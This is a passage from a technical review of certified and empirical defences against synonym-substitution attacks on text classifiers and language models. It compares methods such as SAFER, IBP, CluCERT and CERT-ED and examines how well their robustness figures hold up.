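| Clean accuracy | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

Raising $K$ shrinks the gap between the two accuracies from 22.9 points to 2.4, because more groups fit inside a single substitution set. But the random copies also differ more in meaning from the original. At $K = 1{,}000$ the method resembles the cruder defence that groups whole chains of synonyms, and the base classifier can no longer classify the sentiment of many reviews correctly.

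### Augmentation as a means to a certificate

The vote is useful only if the base classifier does well on randomly altered text. Ye and colleagues therefore train it on such text, drawing new replacements for each batch from the same substitution sets. For BERT, they train only the top layer in this way.

This is the same random augmentation that was a weak defence by itself because it lowers only the average loss. Average performance matters here because the certificate depends on how often the base classifier is right on random copies of the original text. The overlap bound then accounts for the attacker's substitutions.

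The 100-word review from earlier shows the difference. Random copies almost never fool the base classifier, but an attacker who chooses the replacements can, so the base classifier is not robust on this review. If each word and its one substitute form a closed group, they have the same substitution set, so $D = 0$ and random copies of the attacked review have the same distribution as random copies of the original. The vote is almost unanimous for both, and the smoothed classifier is certifiably robust.

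The certificate applies only to the vote, so running the base classifier once per review to save time gives up the guarantee. Even a deployed vote only estimates the exact vote shares that the certificate is about, because it uses a limited number of copies. Certifying 1,250 reviews with 5,000 copies each takes 6.25 million predictions, while IBP takes the equivalent of about 2,500.

### Is 87% better than 74%?

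Ye and colleagues report 87.35% certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB, while Jia and colleagues' best CNN reached 74.2%. These figures are not directly comparable because the attacker's options differ. Jia and colleagues use a filtered list of at most eight neighbours, while Ye and colleagues accept every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, after adjusting the word vectors with counter-fitting and a second procedure.

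They did train IBP models again for their own synonym sets, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Method | Model | Certified accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, Huang and colleagues | CNN | 78.74 |
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74 |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16 |
| SAFER | CNN that reads characters | 82.03 |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 |

The new setting alone raises the score of Jia and colleagues' method by 5.5 points, so these synonym sets may be easier to defend against. On the same kind of network, SAFER leads IBP by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance with 1,250 reviews. Most of the improvement comes from being able to use BERT. On Amazon reviews with five ratings, SAFER's advantage with a CNN is much clearer, at 24.92% against 14.00%, although three quarters of the reviews still have no certificate.

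The paper also describes how TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' attack, reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%, and concludes that the smoothed BERT must keep at least 87.35%. This guarantee holds only if the attack stays within the certified synonym sets. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where attackers had a different synonym list, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was only 39.5%.

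### Certificates for language models

Voting needs only the model's labels, so it also works with a language model behind a paid interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply a related method to ChatGPT-3.5, which is now an old model. They consider an attacker who may replace any $d$ words with anything, including words that aren't synonyms. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
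2. From these $n$ words, the method keeps $s$ at random and replaces the others with similar words, mostly from the dictionary WordNet.
3. It groups the altered texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model classifies the remaining texts, and the majority label wins.

The certificate relies on the random choice in step 2. If none of the attacker's $d$ words is among the $s$ that remain, the attack should have no effect. The probability that at least one remains is

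$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

and the method assumes that no vote share can change by more than $\gamma \Delta_d$. The factor $\gamma$ is the largest probability that the model's answer changes when an altered word remains. It can be as high as 1, but Wang and colleagues set it to roughly the share of votes for the predicted label, assuming that the model's answer is independent of which words remain.

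If the method keeps 4 words of a 20-word text, then $\Delta_1 = 0.20$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.37$. Suppose the predicted class gets 85% of the vote between two classes. With $\gamma = 1$, its share could fall to 65% after one change and 48% after two, which is below half, so the certificate covers one word. With $\gamma = 0.85$, its share could fall only to 54% after two changes, so the approximation alone doubles the certificate to two words.

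The other steps leave gaps too. The derivation requires the replacements in step 2 to depend only on the words that remain, but a synonym of a removed word depends on the removed word. The bound applies to votes over all random copies, but the method counts only the votes in the largest group. The guarantee covers only the shortened input from step 1, and one change in the full text could make the language model select different words. The reported numbers are therefore estimates of certified robustness, not strict lower bounds.

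Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT's certificates cover an average of 1.58 replaced words on SST-2, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK, which hides words without filling them in, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 with the same shortening step. Certifying each dataset takes up to two million classifications, because each of its 2,000 inputs has 1,000 altered copies. CluCERT is still about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method that also uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

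### When "certified" means "survived an attack"

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB for its Growth Bound Matrix. The matrix bounds the network's first derivatives, and the bound itself is valid. Training penalises the sum of the matrix's entries, which fell from 96.50 to 45.33 for a bidirectional LSTM.

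However, the 84.3% is the model's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches with a population of candidate texts and takes synonyms from the dictionary HowNet. It is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a lower bound. Bouri and Saoud compare it with 67.6% for IBP, which is also an accuracy under PSO. Two other attacks lowered the same LSTM's accuracy further, PWWS to 76.8% and the genetic attack to 77.8%, so 84.3% overstates its accuracy against an attacker who may use any of the three.

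Computing a real certificate from the matrix would be difficult for an LSTM. The formula covers one step, in which the network reads one word and updates its state. A synonym early in a review changes the state at every later step, so a proof would have to combine the bounds over hundreds of steps, and any slack in them could build up.

The method's main practical advantage is speed. Training the LSTM for one epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes using IBP. For a CNN, an epoch took 2 seconds, compared with 5 using IBP. Bouri and Saoud also tested S4, a newer type of network that updates its state with linear operations, but it kept only 42.6% accuracy under the PSO attack.

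With BERT, the reported result is 90.6% under TextFooler, against 10.3% for an undefended BERT. Bouri and Saoud derive bounds only for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, so the bounds can cover the layers on top of BERT but not BERT itself, where a synonym may already have changed every word's vector. Several comparison figures, including the 10.3%, match Li and colleagues' benchmark to the decimal. If Bouri and Saoud took them from there, the defences may have faced different versions of the attack.

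The successor method, S-GBT, also limits the second derivatives. For an LSTM with 300 word-vector coordinates and 64 hidden units, this increases the number of bounds from about 27,000 to almost 12 million. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but this is again accuracy under PSO. It is also not a share of all questions, because they attacked only those the CNN had already classified correctly, and the CNN's accuracy on unmodified questions is only 63.3%.

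Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all texts that the model classifies correctly under attack. The table does this for PSO, in per cent:

| Data and model | Growth Bound Matrix, reported | S-GBT, reported | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3 | 92.3 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo, CNN | 67.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 | 57.4 |
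| Yahoo, LSTM | 68.6 | 89.8 | 66.4 | 59.6 |

The Growth Bound Matrix figures are identical in both papers, and the 2025 paper describes them as accuracies on randomly chosen test texts. If that description is right, S-GBT did worse than its predecessor in all four cases, and its reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo is a loss of about 10.

### Language models without a defence

Much less evidence exists on how undefended current language models perform as classifiers under a synonym attack. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tests a related use, in which a language model grades students' answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of the grades more than typing errors, scanning errors or added words did, while paraphrasing had little effect. An augmentation tool made the replacements without searching for ones that would cause errors, so a guided attack would probably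 do more damage. But some replacements changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, and in those cases a lower grade may have been correct.

Wang and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, with RanMASK or CluCERT defending it. On SST-2, TextBugger, which also makes typing errors, succeeded 52.3% of the time against RanMASK and 41.3% against CluCERT. The accuracy these rates imply depends on the denominator. Alzantot and colleagues counted successes as a share of the texts that the model had originally classified correctly, while *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all test texts. Vicuna's clean accuracy with CluCERT was 91.0%, so its accuracy under attack would be 53.4% by the first definition and 49.7% by the second. The comparison leaves out undefended Vicuna, so it can't show how much either method helped.

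## Does the robustness hold if the synonym list is wrong or the attacker leaves it?

Certified accuracy and attack accuracy are both unreliable if the synonym list is wrong, but they fail in different ways. Let $R(S)$ be a model's robust accuracy when the attacker uses list $S$, and let $S^*$ be an ideal list that contains every true synonym and no other words.

If $S$ contains all of $S^*$ plus some words that don't mean the same, the extra words can only add errors:

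$$\text{certified} \;\le\; R(S) \;\le\; R(S^*)$$

Certified accuracy is then still a valid lower bound on robustness to genuine synonyms. But attack accuracy may be lower than $R(S^*)$, because the attack may succeed only with words that aren't synonyms. In the earlier example of ten reviews, attack accuracy was 70%. If every error in reviews 8 and 9 depends on such a word, the model could be robust to genuine synonyms on eight of the ten reviews.

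If $S$ contains only genuine synonyms but misses some, attack accuracy is still an upper bound on $R(S^*)$, but certified accuracy may exceed it because the proof doesn't cover the missing words. Real lists both miss genuine synonyms and include words that aren't synonyms.

### Are the substitutes synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that the PWWS attack made in news articles. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet but ignores which sense of a word the text uses. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms for another sense. For example, WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of "recommend" used in "I highly recommend it", but lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense.

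Lists built from word vectors contained even fewer synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. On average, 0.22 of them were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and the other 27 were none of these. When the 30 words came from BERT instead, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense, and some lists contained antonyms.

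The usual filters remove few of these words:

- **Word similarity** separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but hardly separates right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. Chiang and Lee measured 0.627 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter threshold tends to keep other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", which are often ungrammatical in context.
- **Sentence similarity** fell about as much when they inserted antonyms as when they inserted synonyms.
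- **A grammar checker** found an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where they had put 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

These results depend on WordNet, which is a strict standard for this purpose because a clumsy sentence like "I highly advocate it" is still clearly praise. Jia and colleagues' lists are also shorter and pass through a language-model filter, so they may contain a smaller share of unsuitable words.

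### Did the attacks preserve the meaning?

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used human ratings instead of a dictionary to judge whether replacements preserved meaning. It tested four attacks on BERT models that classify news articles and short Yelp reviews. Two of the attacks, BAE and BERT-Attack, take their replacements from a language model. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 replacements in context, scoring from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

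| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the basis for their conclusion that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the estimate is

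$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%.

The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are probably stricter when a sentence contains several changes. But valid replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case where 24% of the altered texts contain only valid replacements and the rest contain none, 24% of the attacks would be valid.

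The result also depends on the question asked. *Text-CRS* (2023) asked ChatGPT whether whole altered texts were similar in meaning to the originals. It said yes for 58% of the news articles and 85% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler. A few bad replacements are easy to overlook in a long text, which is why Hauser and colleagues showed only the changed passage. But a replacement can change a phrase's meaning without changing the review's sentiment, which is what a sentiment classifier has to get right. Hauser and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that BERT was right in 96% to 99% of the apparent errors.

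Word counts suggest another reason the attacks succeed. In the news data, the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training texts, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. Of the removed words, 67% were more typical of the article's correct topic than of any other, compared with 25% of the replacements, the rate expected by chance with four topics. Even a classifier that only counts words would make mistakes on such texts.

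### How much of the fragility comes from bad substitutes?

The same BERT models looked far more robust when Hauser and colleagues made the attack rules stricter by requiring a word similarity of at least 0.5. On news articles, the success rate of the PWWS attack fell from 65.0% to 16.4%, and that of BERT-Attack from 79.4% to 20.7%.

TextFooler already has this rule, but the tested version compares each altered text with the one before it instead of the original, so the meaning can drift. The table shows TextFooler's success rate, in per cent, when the sentence check uses the original text. The ordinary models are the same in every row.

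| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News, ordinary | News, augmented | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8 | 55.6 | 91.4 | 38.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0 | 16.1 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 25.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 2.9 |

So an undefended model can seem very fragile or fairly robust, depending on the rules. The strictest row isn't necessarily the most accurate, because tighter thresholds also exclude good synonyms. Some replacements that the workers rated as valid had low similarity scores.

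The method that produces the augmented models uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most in each training text, then replaces them with random neighbours. It favours less similar neighbours because attacks do too. Training on news articles took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for online adversarial training. The success rate of TextFooler's original version then fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on news articles and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews.

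Hauser and colleagues also add a step at test time that replaces 40% of the words at random in eight copies of the incoming text and adds up the logits. With this step, every attack they tested on the augmented models succeeded less than 5% of the time. However, they ran the attacks against the models without the step and applied it only to the finished texts. They acknowledge that an attacker would face the whole system. These results therefore show that many altered texts are easy to repair, but not that the complete defence would withstand a direct attack. The results for augmentation alone are more reliable because the attacks targeted those models directly.

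### When the model should change its answer

A model that resists bad substitutes may have learned to ignore differences that matter. A model that gave the same answer throughout the perturbation space of every possible text would have to treat each word like its neighbours, those neighbours like their own neighbours, and so on. The large group of linked words that Jia and colleagues found contains both "good" and "terrible", so the model would have to classify "good film" and "terrible film" alike.

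Jia and colleagues considered giving each chain of synonyms a single word vector but rejected this because it would lose too much information. Their certificates apply to individual reviews and cover only direct neighbours of the original words. The model can still change its answer further along the chain if it is not robust at some text in between. Robustness at every text can't be the goal, because it would make the classifier useless.

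Even direct neighbours can cause this problem. Suppose "compelling" and "unconvincing" are on each other's lists. A classifier must label both versions positive to be robust on "a compelling film", but both negative to be robust on "an unconvincing film", so its robust accuracy on this pair can't exceed 50%. In a longer review, a model trained for certified robustness can still earn a certificate by relying on other words, but it then loses the useful evidence from these two. This may explain part of the eight-point drop in clean accuracy for Jia and colleagues' CNN, though they did not measure how much.

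Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested for this kind of damage directly in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, which should usually change the correct answer. The attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. They used two sentence-pair tasks, MNLI and QQP. MNLI is similar to SNLI, and in QQP the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT, so lower is better in every column. "Adversarial training" is Yoo and Qi's method.

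| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial training | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced training | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER's training gave by far the best protection against synonyms but made BERT more vulnerable to antonyms. The same happened with RoBERTa, a similar network, whose antonym error rate on MNLI rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's clean accuracy only fell from 84.0% to 83.8%, so someone who checked only that would have missed the damage. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on antonym errors.

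Chen and colleagues call SAFER certified robust training, but its training step is random augmentation. They did not test IBP because it scales poorly to networks like BERT. IBP also trains a model to ignore differences between listed words, so it could cause the same problem, but this experiment can't confirm that. The synonym lists may be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues describe them as neighbours in GloVe, where opposites can be close together. If they did not use counter-fitted vectors, some training texts may have had a word replaced by its antonym but kept the original label.

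Their own method, balanced training, shows the model both kinds of change. If $d$ measures distance between the network's internal representations, $x_s$ is the text with synonyms and $x_a$ is the text with an antonym, one version adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

This loss is zero when the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least $m$. Balanced training greatly reduced antonym errors but lost more than half of SAFER's gain against synonyms on MNLI.

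### Would a better list solve the problem?

A better list solves part of the problem. Ivgi and Berant allowed only replacements that kept the part of speech, passed a check on sentence meaning and did not make the text much less predictable to a language model. They had graduate students label SST-2 texts, with each student seeing only one version of a text. The students labelled 97.0% of the originals and 94.4% of BFF's variants correctly. This tests whether the correct label survives, which is what matters for a classifier, and it includes the texts that an attack would choose. Chiang and Lee also recommend human checks and lists that distinguish between the senses of a word.

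Existing certificates stay valid when filters remove words from the synonym list, and retraining on the shorter list may recover some clean accuracy. But strict filters also remove genuine synonyms, which a real attacker can still use. Ivgi and Berant accepted this because they aimed to compare training methods.

Jia and colleagues call robustness to word replacement "a necessary (but not sufficient) property" of models that truly understand language. This is a reasonable defence of certificates over a limited list, but only if the listed words preserve the label. If "unconvincing" is on the list for "compelling", a model that understands the text should change its prediction when one replaces the other, and so fail the test.

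### Words from another list

An IBP certificate can cover an unlisted word by accident. In the earlier two-word example, the box for "good" and "fine" is $[0.6, 1.0] \times [0.2, 0.4]$. The word "decent" at $(0.8, 0.3)$ would lie inside the box, so the proof would cover it too. But "pleasing" at $(0.1, 0.5)$ would lie outside, and the model $2a - b$ would wrongly give "pleasing film" a score of $-0.1$. The proof will rarely cover unlisted words in practice, because a real word vector has many coordinates and every one of them must fall within the box's range.

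The model may still classify many texts correctly when an attacker uses unlisted words. The learned word layer in Jia and colleagues' model applies the same map to all words, so training on listed synonyms also changes the vectors of unlisted ones. This could make the model more robust to substitutions from other lists, but Jia and colleagues tested it only on a filtered version of the training list.

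There is some direct evidence that robustness from augmentation transfers to attacks that draw synonyms from other sources. Hauser and colleagues augmented with counter-fitted neighbours, while PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and BERT-Attack takes them from a language model. On Yelp, augmentation reduced the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack by about two thirds each. On news articles, the reductions were 38%, 34% and 10%, respectively. However, Hauser and colleagues restricted PWWS and BERT-Attack to words within the similarity range used in training, so these attacks used different sources of words but did not fully leave the space of substitutions covered by training.

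Without this restriction, the gain can be much smaller. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, adversarial augmentation helped far less against BERT-Attack than against TextFooler, while FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list, helped about equally against both.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) also found that training toxic-language classifiers on examples from several attacks made them more robust to attacks they had not seen, though slightly less accurate on ordinary texts. The unseen attacks came from the same family as the training attacks, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

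None of these experiments trains the same network with IBP and with augmentation on one list and then tests both on another. The closest comparison, by Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues, found that the two CNNs scored almost the same against words far from the originals. But only the IBP-trained CNN was tested on words from a source not used in its training, and replacements that distant may have changed the correct label. So it is still unclear which method's gains transfer better.

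### Insertions, deletions and rewordings

An attacker can also add or remove words. *CERT-ED* (2024) points out that word substitutions are only some of the changes an adversary can make, and that insertion attacks have also succeeded. A certificate with one synonym set per position doesn't apply to a text with a different number of words.

*Text-CRS* tested SAFER on texts that had already fooled an undefended model. SAFER certified 86.5% of the texts in which TextFooler had replaced words, and since a certified text must be classified correctly, its accuracy on them was at least that high. Its accuracy was 80.0% on reordered texts, 71.8% on texts with inserted synonyms and 66.8% on texts with deleted words. Accuracy was therefore at least 14.7 points lower for insertions than for replacements, and at least 19.7 points lower for deletions.

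These figures probably overstate SAFER's robustness, because nobody searched for errors in SAFER itself. They also don't show how much its training helped. Another ordinary BERT might have classified many of the same texts correctly, but the comparison includes neither such a model nor an augmented model without voting. CISS is the only method compared that uses IBP, and it combines IBP with voting. On IMDB, CISS scored between 24.8% and 33.0% on every kind of change, including TextFooler's replacements, so attacks that leave the list can't explain its low results.

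*Text-CRS* proposes broader certificates, based on voting over texts with shuffled words, noisy word vectors or random deletions. Its best certified accuracy, averaged over all settings, was 90.2%, close to the 91.2% that ordinary models achieved on clean text. But certified accuracy fell as the permitted change grew, reaching zero beyond a certain size.

*CERT-ED* certifies that a classifier's label will not change within a given edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. This needs no synonym list, but it makes the classifier more likely to keep the same label when it should change. Adding "not" to "this is a good film" is one edit, so a certificate for one edit would require the classifier to give both sentences the same label.

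Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study rewordings of whole sentences. In one of their examples, a chatbot must recognise every way of asking whether it is human. They represent each sentence as a single vector and try to prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region around that vector. Larger regions contain more new rewordings but are harder to verify. Regions built around real rewordings were easier to verify and contained more new rewordings than regions of a fixed shape around one sentence.

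In their experiments, searching for harmful points inside these regions during training generally made networks easier to verify than data augmentation or standard adversarial training did, without reducing the coverage of new rewordings. This suggests that the choice of region matters, not just the number of extra examples, but the comparison did not include IBP training.

A verified region can contain sentences that need a different answer. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and one result was a question about whether the listener enjoyed conversations. If the new question's vector lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will wrongly treat it as the original question.
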